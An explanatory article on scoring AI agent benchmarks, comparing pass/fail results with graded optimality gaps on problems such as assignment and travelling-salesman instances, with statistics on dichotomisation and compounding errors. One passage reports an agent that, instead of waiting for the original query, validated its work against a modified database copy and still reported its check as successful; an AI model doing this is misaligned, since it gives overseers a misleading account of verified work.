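# Graded scores from algorithmic problems with known answers, compared with pass/fail scoring of AI agents

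## Pass/fail scoring and problems with a known best answer

An AI agent is a model that acts over several steps to complete a task, for example by running commands, calling tools or exchanging messages. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what agents can do, and programs that check the results. Evaluators give every agent the same tasks and publish the share that each one completed.

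Agent benchmarks usually reduce each run to one bit, pass or fail, according to Dong, Zhan and Hu's *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026). An evaluator can instead give the agent an algorithmic problem whose best answer a computer can find and prove to be optimal, such as the cheapest way to assign jobs to workers. The evaluator can then measure how far the agent's answer falls short of the best one, and can make the problem harder by making it larger.

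### How a run becomes a pass or a fail

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. Merrill and Shaw released its second version in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025) as a harder and better checked replacement for the first. The second version has 89 tasks in fields such as software engineering, security and data science. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment where the agent works), a set of tests and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

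In the task "query-optimize", the agent receives a database of English words and a query that takes about five minutes to run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a paper on using language models to judge agents' work, reproduces the instruction to make the query "as efficient as possible" while keeping its output the same. Once the agent has saved its version, a hidden test runs it and measures the runtime. The test gives a 1 to a correct query with a runtime below a threshold and a 0 to anything else, then discards the runtime.

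If the threshold were, say, ten seconds, a query that took nine seconds and one that took a tenth of a second would both score 1. A query that took eleven seconds would score 0, the same as one that returned the wrong rows. The agent is told to write the fastest query it can, but the score shows only whether the query was fast enough.

Attempts that score 0 can also differ from one another. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* compares two attempts at the task by the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. In both, the agent saved a faster query and reported that its own check had succeeded. In the attempt that scored 1, it had waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the attempt that scored 0, it gave up waiting, made a modified copy of the database on which the original query ran faster, and compared its answer with the output from the copy. An agent that saved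 no query at all would also have scored 0.

These details belong to version 2.0. In May 2026 the benchmark's maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) lists query-optimize among them because its instructions and its tests assumed different dialects of SQL, the language of database queries. (The announcement names PostgreSQL and Spark SQL; the instruction in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* asks for SQLite.)

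Dong and colleagues read the tests of all 89 tasks and found 18 whose tests, like query-optimize's, compare a measured quantity with a threshold. The tests for the other tasks check for a unique correct end state or something else, and most of those tasks have no obvious quantity to use as a graded score.

Terminal-Bench's headline figure is the fraction of tasks solved. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, an agent running on GPT-5.5 solved 21 tasks in a 36-task subset, a pass rate of 58.33%. Each task contributed either 0 or 1 to that percentage, with no partial credit.

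SWE-bench Verified scores each task pass or fail by running tests on the agent's code. Its tasks come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with the fix that the project's developers had accepted. The Verified version, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), keeps 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent solved the reported problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent passes the task only if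 every test in both groups passes.

Tasks in the original SWE-bench have about 121 tests on average, and an edit that fails just one test scores 0, the same as an edit that breaks the whole program. Counting passed tests would be a poor remedy because only about nine of the 121 concern the reported problem, so an agent that changed nothing would already pass about 112. A useful graded score has to track the quality of the work, and it is hard to find a measure that does this for software repair.

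### A small problem with a known best answer

Some problems already include that quantity. For example, three workers, A, B and C, must each take one of three jobs, and each worker charges a different price for each job.

| Worker | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The task is to share out the jobs at the lowest total cost, which mathematicians call the assignment problem. The prices come from the example in the documentation for *linear_sum_assignment*, a routine in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. This table of prices is one *instance*, or concrete case, of the problem.

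A *feasible answer* obeys all the rules, even if it is a poor answer. In this example, each worker must get exactly one job and each job exactly one worker, which leaves six feasible answers. The *objective value* is the number the solver tries to minimize, here the total cost, or in other problems maximize. The *optimum* is the best objective value of any feasible answer, and the *optimality gap* is the difference between an answer's objective value and the optimum.

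| Job for A | Job for B | Job for C | Total cost | Optimality gap | Pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Since the table lists every feasible answer, it also proves that the optimum is 5. SciPy's routine returns the same assignment.

An obvious shortcut is to pick the remaining pair with the lowest cost each time. B takes job 2 for 0, C takes job 3 for 2, and A is left with job 1 for 4, for a total of 6. The first step is a mistake, because moving B to job 1 adds 2 but frees job 2 for A, which saves 3. An agent that answers 6 has understood the rules and followed a sensible method that misses one exchange, while an agent that answers 11 has found the worst assignment. If passing means reaching the optimum, both score 0. The evaluator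 could relax the pass mark to 6, but then the shortcut would score the same as the optimum.

The *verifier* is the program that checks an answer and returns a verdict or a score (Anthropic uses "grader" for much the same thing). For this problem, it first confirms that every worker and every job appears exactly once, then adds up the three prices and compares the total with the optimum of 5. The validity check comes first because an answer that sends both A and B to job 2 and C to job 3 costs only 3, but leaves job 1 undone. A verifier that checked only the cost would rank this invalid answer first.

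A *graded score* can fall between failure and full success, depending on how good the answer is. It might give most of the credit to an answer that costs 6 and none to an answer that costs 11. A gap of 1 means more when the optimum is 5 than when it is 500, so evaluators often divide the gap by the optimum. By that measure, the shortcut is 20% above the best answer and the worst assignment is 120% above it.

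Query-optimize also has an objective value, the runtime, but it has no known optimum like the number 5. Nobody has proved how fast the fastest correct query would be, so an evaluator who kept the runtime could compare it only with the runtimes of other queries. Many benchmarks that already use graded scores also lack a known optimum. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from programming contests in which the true optimum is out of computational reach and contestants compete for the best score they can get, sometimes for two weeks. It ranks an AI system among the human contestants. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs that language models write for large optimization problems, measures the relative gap from the answer of Gurobi, a commercial solver. Unlike a gap from a proven optimum, this gap can be negative, because the model's program can beat the solver.

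### Three claims for problems with known answers

The argument for using such problems to evaluate agents consists of three claims. The first is that an evaluator can check the answer with certainty. With three workers, the evaluator can simply list every assignment. Listing soon becomes impractical, since ten workers allow 3,628,800 assignments and twenty allow more than two quintillion, but exact algorithms like the one in SciPy find the optimum without checking them all. Software tests don't provide the same certainty. When developers reviewed a sample of the original SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test required a warning message in an exact wording that the agent could not have known. OpenAI removed the tasks it found faulty in this way, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still labels the cleaned-up benchmark "Flawed".

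*AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) presents an agent benchmark built on this first claim. It covers ten families of optimization problems, including routing, scheduling and vehicle dispatch. The agent is not shown the instance, so it has to gather prices, capacities and other facts through tools, on a limited budget, and then commit to one decision. The researchers solved every instance beforehand with an exact algorithm, and again with a second, independently written program to guard against programming errors.

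The second claim is that an evaluator can set the difficulty in advance. SWE-bench uses existing problem reports, so OpenAI's reviewers could only estimate afterwards how long each would take a developer. They estimated under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 Verified tasks and over an hour for 45. A program that generates assignment problems, however, can produce a table for three workers or for thirty. The number of workers is a *difficulty parameter*, a setting that makes instances easier or harder. The AlgoWorlds generators have settings for size and for structure, meaning how strongly one choice constrains the others. Xu and colleagues then count the basic operations that the exact algorithm performs on each instance and use the counts to define four workload levels. They use three instances per family at each level and two versions of the tools for every instance, which gives 240 tasks.

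The third claim is that an evaluator can measure how far an answer is from the optimum. In one AlgoWorlds task, the model GPT-5.6 Sol gathered all the information it needed and planned a valid route through a transit network. The route was quicker than the optimal one but involved expensive transfers, and its objective value was 63.3% too high. A pass/fail score for optimality would rate this route the same as one that narrowly missed the optimum. AlgoWorlds reports exact optimality as its main result, along with a graded score that runs from 0 for a fixed mediocre answer to 1 for the optimum. The leading models usually produced feasible answers, but the best of the seven models reached the exact optimum in only 38.61% of cases, which leaves many feasible answers that a graded score can distinguish.

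Some of the claims can be true without the others. ALE-Bench measures quality finely even though no optimum is known. With a sudoku, a program can check a completed grid with certainty, and a setter can make the puzzle harder, but there is no measure by which one valid solution is better than another.

### Two sources of gradation

Even the sudoku can yield a graded result if the evaluator sets many puzzles of varying difficulty. An agent might solve nearly all of the easy ones, half of the moderate ones and none of the hardest. Each puzzle is still scored pass or fail, but the pass rates plotted against difficulty form a graded *success curve*. This method needs a verifier and a way to control difficulty, but no objective value.

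The other source of gradation is partial credit within one instance, such as for an assignment with an objective value of 6 when the minimum is 5. A single run is enough to produce a partial score if the problem has an objective value. The evaluator also needs to know the optimum to express the score as a distance from the best possible answer.

Pass rates and partial scores can rank the same agents differently. For example, one agent might always find the cheapest assignment for up to eight workers but give nearly random answers for more. Another might use a good approximate method at every size, so that its assignments cost about 3% more than the cheapest and are almost never optimal. The first agent has a much higher pass rate on small instances, and both pass rates are near zero on large ones. The second agent's partial scores are slightly lower on small instances and much higher on large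 ones. An evaluator who wants to know how large a problem an agent can solve exactly should therefore use pass rates by problem size, but partial scores are more useful if a decent assignment for thirty workers is enough.

The headline percentage of SWE-bench Verified provides neither. It averages passes and fails over tasks of mixed difficulty. Evaluators can use the reviewers' time estimates to split the tasks into easier and harder groups, but those estimates are human guesses about the work involved, whereas the evaluator chooses the number of workers in an assignment problem.

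## What a single pass/fail result leaves out

Medical researchers often turn a measurement into a yes or no, for example by classing patients above a certain blood pressure as "hypertensive". In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) argue that researchers should usually keep the measurement. Splitting a group into high and low at the median reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, by as much as discarding a third of the data would. For someone comparing AI agents, 300 runs with a pass/fail score would then give about as much power as 200 with a graded score.

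Someone has to design a graded score and defend it, whereas a pass rate is easy to understand. Whether the graded score is worth the effort depends mostly on where the pass mark lies and how the agents' scores are distributed.

### The price in extra runs

Suppose that two agents' graded scores each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. One agent's average score is slightly higher, by *d*, and each agent makes *n* runs.

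With graded scores, the evaluator compares the two averages. The true difference is *d*, and the variance of the observed difference is 2/*n*. Dividing *d*² by this variance gives *nd*²/2, a measure of the strength of the evidence.

With pass/fail scores, the evaluator sets a pass mark *z* standard deviations above the average and compares pass rates. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of scores below the mark and φ(*z*) the height of the bell curve at the mark. An improvement of *d* raises the pass rate by about φ(*z*)*d*. A single pass/fail result has a variance of Φ(*z*)(1−Φ(*z*)), so the strength of the evidence is *n*φ(*z*)²*d*² / [2Φ(*z*)(1−Φ(*z*))].

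Dividing the second result by the first gives the relative efficiency of the pass/fail score, in which *n* and *d* cancel out:

φ(*z*)² / [Φ(*z*)(1−Φ(*z*))]

| Pass mark | Pass rate | Relative efficiency | Pass/fail runs that match 100 graded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average (*z* = 0) | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.13 | 763 |

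The first row shows the one-third loss described by Altman and Royston. In the last row, nearly every run fails, so most runs provide almost no information, and the comparison needs over seven times as many runs. A very easy pass mark is just as inefficient, because the formula gives the same value for −*z* as for *z*. Uttl (2008), in *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, describes a memory test on which younger and older adults both scored 98%. An earlier review had counted this result as evidence that age made no difference, but the test was too easy to show one.

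Sample sizes for medical trials agree with the formula. In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) calculated how many patients a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A trial that compares averages needs 526 patients per group. A trial that counts patients above a threshold needs 827 per group if the threshold is midway between the two averages, 1,204 if it is one standard deviation above that midpoint and 4,053 if it is two above. Dividing 526 by these numbers gives 0.64, 0.44 and 0.13.

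Altman and Royston note that four or five groups can preserve nearly all the information, so an evaluator can avoid most of the loss without a finely tuned scale. For the assignment problem, the groups might be optimal, within 5% of optimal, within 20%, worse, and invalid.

Moving the pass mark can also change which agent ranks higher. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, gives each run a score and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Its developers ranked the agents by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts, then repeated the ranking with other pass marks. They compared each new ranking with the original by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.93 for a pass mark of 0.80 and 0.74 for 0.90. At 0.90, about one pair of agents in eight changed places. An evaluator should therefore fix the pass mark before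 seeing any results. Altman and Royston warn that researchers who try several cutoffs and keep the most convincing one will exaggerate the difference and often find one that isn't there.

### When scores do not follow a bell curve

Agents' scores often have a spike at exactly 0 because many runs end without a feasible answer. The formula doesn't apply to such scores, and grading can even make a comparison worse. Suppose one agent finds a feasible answer in 10% of its runs, and those answers score 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A second agent finds feasible answers slightly more often, with the same distribution of scores. If every feasible answer passes, a similar calculation shows that the graded comparison needs about 28% more runs than the pass/fail one. Grading only adds noise here because the agents differ only in how often they find an answer.

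Snapinn and Jiang describe another exception, in which two groups have the same average but different spreads. One agent's solutions might always be about 5% worse than optimal, while another's are sometimes optimal and sometimes much worse. Their average scores could be equal even though only the second agent ever passes. Comparing only the averages would hide this difference, but the pass rates or a plot of all the scores would show it.

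Optimality gaps also tend to be lopsided, with many small values and a few very large ones. *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates* recommends splitting such data at about the 67th percentile instead of the median. But its analysis concerns patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, and the best cutoff for outcomes may differ.

When agents score 0 on a pass/fail measure, an evaluator should check whether they achieved nothing or the scoring rule hid partial success before deciding that grading is pointless. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, runs that scored 0 on the pass/fail measure still passed between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average. Failed runs by the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed about 65%, and those by the weaker Kimi K2.6 passed about 52%, a difference that the pass/fail score hides.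 As with SWE-bench, though, these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests an agent would pass by doing nothing.

### How small errors compound

Agent tasks usually take many steps, and a single uncorrected mistake can turn the whole run into a fail. If a task has *L* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For a task of 20 steps:

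| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 70% to 80% gets two more steps right on average, but its pass rate stays close to zero. An improvement from 90% to 99% is slightly smaller, yet it raises the pass rate from 12% to 82%. Someone who saw only the pass rates would conclude that the agent had made no progress for a long time and then suddenly learned the task.

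The same calculation gives the length of task an agent can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives that an agent with accuracy *p* per step has a success rate of *s* on tasks of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps, although the improvement would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps.

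Real agents don't have a constant *p*. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because the models saw their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

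*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the constant-error idea to whole tasks, measuring their length by the time a human would need. If the idea holds, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord abandoned the hypothesis in 2026, concluding that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates can't establish whether the risk declines within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces the same curve as a declining risk, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, largely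 because the prompts contained longer lists. The formula *p*^*L* explains why pass rates can jump, but it is too simple to predict a particular agent's results.

Zhao also cites an analysis of runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When the same agent repeated a task, its runs all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. An evaluator who needs more pass/fail results will therefore usually learn more from new instances than from repeating old ones.

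### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers studying how language models are trained ran into this problem on a larger scale. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have and small ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives a well-known example. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

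Compounding alone could produce such a jump. If an answer consists of three equally difficult digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so its growth slows while the growth in whole-answer accuracy speeds up.

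Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in general form in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They assumed that a model's error on each token, the unit of text it produces, shrinks smoothly as the model grows. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *L* tokens right is *p*^*L*, which rises sharply as the model grows, while the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1−*p*), falls smoothly.

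"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Four models of the GPT-3 family multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. But performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the right answer. The original tests had also been too small to tell a low success rate from zero, and adding more questions showed that even the small models' exact-match accuracy was above chance.

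Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the sudden abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two pass/fail metrics accounted for more than 92% of them. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the model rates the correct option highest and 0 otherwise.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. An evaluator could make a similar mistake with the three-worker assignment problem in the previous section by counting how many workers have the same job as in the optimal answer. Giving A, B and C jobs 3, 2 and 1 costs 6, just 1 above the optimum, but has no matches. Giving them jobs 2, 3 and 1 costs 9 but has one match. Counting matches would rank the worse answer higher, so the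 evaluator should grade answers by their cost.

Other researchers found jumps that remained whichever metric they used. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted the test results of models of three sizes during training against the training loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four tests, including the exam benchmark MMLU, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The researchers found the same turning point in the probability that the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval. The Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved earlier, but was still no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal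 probability.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. They randomly reset part of a small language model, retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random starting points. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models fell into two clusters. Some scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. In their addition experiments, the share of successful models grew gradually with size, although a series with one model per size could show a sudden jump.

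Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that within single training runs, the probability a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to, and copying those attention patterns into the earlier version recovered most of the gain. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

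A sudden rise in an agent's pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. A graded score can show gradual progress that the pass rate hides, although sometimes there was no gradual progress.

### Which metrics separate models reliably

A finer score is useful only if it separates good models from bad ones by more than its own random variation. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 30 benchmarks. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last saved versions of its training run, relative to its average. On benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, the ranking of small models more often correctly predicted the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data.

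The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small models fail nearly all such problems, so their pass rates are mostly noise. Across all the benchmarks, using bits per byte made the predicted rankings more accurate in 90% of cases.

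It was less reliable for predicting a large model's actual score, reducing the error on 73.3% of the benchmarks. The error grew from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions.

These results support continuous measures for models near the bottom of the scale but are only indirect evidence for partial credit. Bits per byte requires access to the model's probabilities and one reference text, whereas an agent may reach a good answer in many ways. Direct tests of partial credit have had mixed results. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), partial credit settled comparisons of robots in fewer trials, but when Dong and colleagues rescored published agent runs, partial credit for results below the reference solution generally did not help.

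### When to use a graded score

Graded scores help most when runs are expensive, nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail, and the answers still differ in quality. If the pass rate is 2% and an evaluator can afford only 50 runs per agent, each agent will succeed about once, which is too few to rank the agents. This often happens with long tasks, because the pass rate stays near zero until the agent rarely makes a mistake.

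Pass/fail scoring loses little when the runs fall into two clusters, such as perfect answers and useless ones, with the pass mark between them. It is also adequate when about half the runs pass and extra runs cost very little, since running about 57% more makes up for the loss.

Sometimes the pass mark itself matters. Snapinn and Jiang accept splitting results at a threshold when the threshold decides something, such as whether a patient goes to hospital. Similarly, a delivery plan that has to fit into one working day may have no practical value if it runs slightly over. But Snapinn and Jiang reject the common argument that a strict threshold guarantees an important difference, because with enough patients, even a trivial difference in the share above the threshold becomes statistically significant.

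A graded score can also leave out something the pass condition includes. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, gives each run a final score but passes only runs that meet the threshold on every metric and workload. Most runs that beat the human reference's final score still failed, and some runs passed with a final score no higher than the reference's. An evaluator who cares about all the requirements therefore also needs the pass rate.

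When a problem has a known optimum, recording both the pass/fail result and the score takes almost no extra work, because the verifier already has to compute the objective value to decide whether the answer passes. If the evaluator saves that value for every run, along with whether the answer was feasible, anyone can later apply a different pass mark or grading scale without running the agents again.

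## Choosing a problem whose answer can be proved correct

An optimality gap is correct only if the answer is feasible, its objective value is right and the stated optimum is the best possible value. An evaluator can prove all three for some problems, but for others the stated optimum is only a good guess.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it rejects every incorrect answer and *complete* if it accepts every correct one. A perfect verifier is both. For the three-worker problem, a verifier that added up the costs without checking the jobs would be unsound, since it would accept an assignment that leaves job 1 undone. The SWE-bench test that required an exact warning message was incomplete, since it rejected working fixes.

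A verifier can be complete for one question and incomplete for a closely related one. *Learning to Coordinate Symbolic Tools* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to show that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares with positive weights. For example, (*x*² + *xy*)² + 2(*x* − *y*)² can't be negative, because neither square can. The verifier multiplies out the squares and compares every coefficient with the original polynomial, so it accepts every correct sum of squares and nothing else. But it is an incomplete test of whether a polynomial is ever negative, because some polynomials that are never negative can't be written as such a sum.

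Even a perfect verifier checks answers only against the formal statement of the problem. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every stop on a list. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, found a tour of 42 American cities and proved it was the shortest under a table of adjusted distances. To make the table, they subtracted 11 from each road distance in miles, divided the result by 17 and rounded it to a whole number. They pointed out that, because of the rounding, the optimal tour on the table might not be the shortest in miles, so their proof applies only to the table. If an evaluator showed an agent the mileages but scored its tour on the rounded table, the agent could find the shortest tour in miles and still fail.

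### Finding a good tour and proving that none is shorter

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The instance is a table of about 3.4 billion walking times, one for each pair of bars. A program can easily check a proposed tour by confirming that each bar appears once and adding up 81,998 of those times.

Finding a very good tour was also fairly quick. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the tour-finding specialist Keld Helsgaun received the table on December 10, 2024, and within an hour had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, only 0.09% longer than the optimum. The next day Helsgaun had one of 15,386,177 seconds, and by December 14 three independent runs had reached the same length. Proving that no tour is shorter took about two more months, and the project used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread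 over many machines.

A tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores followed the same pattern. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* records that Helsgaun found the best tour in 16 hours and that proof of its optimality came more than eight weeks later.

An evaluator needs this proof only once per instance, before any agent runs, and can then use the stored optimum to score every answer.

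### Proving optimality with a bound

In the three-worker problem, listing all six assignments proved that the optimum was 5. A shorter proof uses a number for each worker and each job, called a dual price. Workers A, B and C get 0, −1 and 0, and jobs 1, 2 and 3 get 3, 1 and 2. The dual prices of any worker and job must not add up to more than the cost of that pair. The table below subtracts both prices from each cost. No result is negative, so the condition holds.

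| Worker (dual price) | Job 1 (3) | Job 2 (1) | Job 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| B (−1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| C (0) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Every assignment uses each worker once and each job once, so it costs at least the sum of all six dual prices, which is 5. Giving A job 2, B job 1 and C job 3 costs exactly 5, so no assignment can cost less. Any assignment's optimality gap is the sum of its leftover amounts in the table. The shortcut that gave A job 1, B job 2 and C job 3 has leftovers of 1, 0 and 0 and costs 6. The worst assignment has leftovers of 1, 4 and 1 and costs 11.

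The dual prices are a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple program confirm that an answer is correct or optimal. For thirty workers, the certificate has 60 numbers and the program makes only 900 comparisons. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) calls an algorithm "certifying" if it outputs a certificate with every answer. The evaluator then has to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the solver. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* notes that checkers are simple enough to verify formally, while complex algorithms are hard to verify that way.

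The assignment problem always has a dual solution whose value equals the optimum, but a similar bound for the travelling salesman problem is usually slightly below the length of the shortest tour. To compute that bound, researchers start with a relaxed problem in which a tour may use a fraction of the link between two stops. They require the fractions at each stop to add up to two, because a real tour arrives once and leaves once, and they add other rules that every real tour obeys. The relaxed problem still allows every real tour, so its minimum is a lower bound on the length of any tour.

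If a gap remains, researchers split the problem into cases. For the Japanese stores, the best tour took 35,578,434 seconds, and one relaxed problem gave a bound 4,147 seconds lower. Its solution crossed the boundary around one group of stops 2.8 times, but a real tour must cross it an even number of times. The researchers therefore solved one version with at most two crossings and another with at least four. Every real tour belongs to one of these versions, so the lower of their two bounds applies to all tours. That bound was 1,526 seconds below the best tour. The complete proof needed 113,651 subproblems.

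Even a large proof can be much easier to check than to find. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate for a solution that had taken over 136 years of processor time. Checking it took about 569 hours. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and does not use a linear-programming solver, the kind of program that computes the bounds, because such solvers round their numbers and often return slightly invalid solutions, which can produce false bounds. The checker corrects the stored dual values so that they satisfy every condition, and does its arithmetic without rounding errors.

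### Where the optimum comes from

Some problems have an exact algorithm that is fast even on large instances. Examples include finding the shortest path and matching, which includes the assignment problem. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates training problems for language models, gives an example with a grid of numbers. The solver must move from the top left square to the bottom right, going only right or down, so that the numbers along the path have the lowest possible sum. The table shows the lowest total for reaching each square in brackets.

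| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 (2) | 7 (9) | 3 (12) | 1 (13) |
| Row 2 | 5 (7) | 1 (8) | 8 (16) | 4 (17) |
| Row 3 | 3 (10) | 6 (14) | 2 (16) | 9 (25) |
| Row 4 | 1 (11) | 4 (15) | 7 (22) | 2 (24) |

Each total is the square's own number plus the smaller of the totals above it and to its left. The best path goes down the first column and along the bottom row, for a sum of 24. Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives 25. The algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, visits each square once, so even a grid of a million squares is easy to solve.

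The RESYN verifier for this problem checks only the final number. An evaluator who wants a graded score should ask for the path, because an answer of "25" could be the cost of a real path or the result of an addition error.

For NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. An evaluator can still run an exact solver on instances small enough for it to finish, but how small depends on the problem. The Waterloo team's solver, Concorde, solved a tour of 2,141 stops in the city of Daejeon with its default settings. Packing equal squares into the smallest possible larger square is much harder. Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *FrontierCS* that the optimum is still unknown for most cases with more than ten squares.

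An evaluator who uses a *planted solution* chooses the answer first, then builds an instance for which that answer is optimal, so no solver is needed. For an assignment problem, the evaluator can pick an assignment and a set of dual prices, set the cost of each chosen pair to the sum of its two dual prices, and set the cost of every other pair to its sum plus a random extra amount. The dual prices then prove that the chosen assignment is optimal. Chen and colleagues generated their polynomials in a similar way, by choosing up to five weighted squares, multiplying them out and scrambling the terms.

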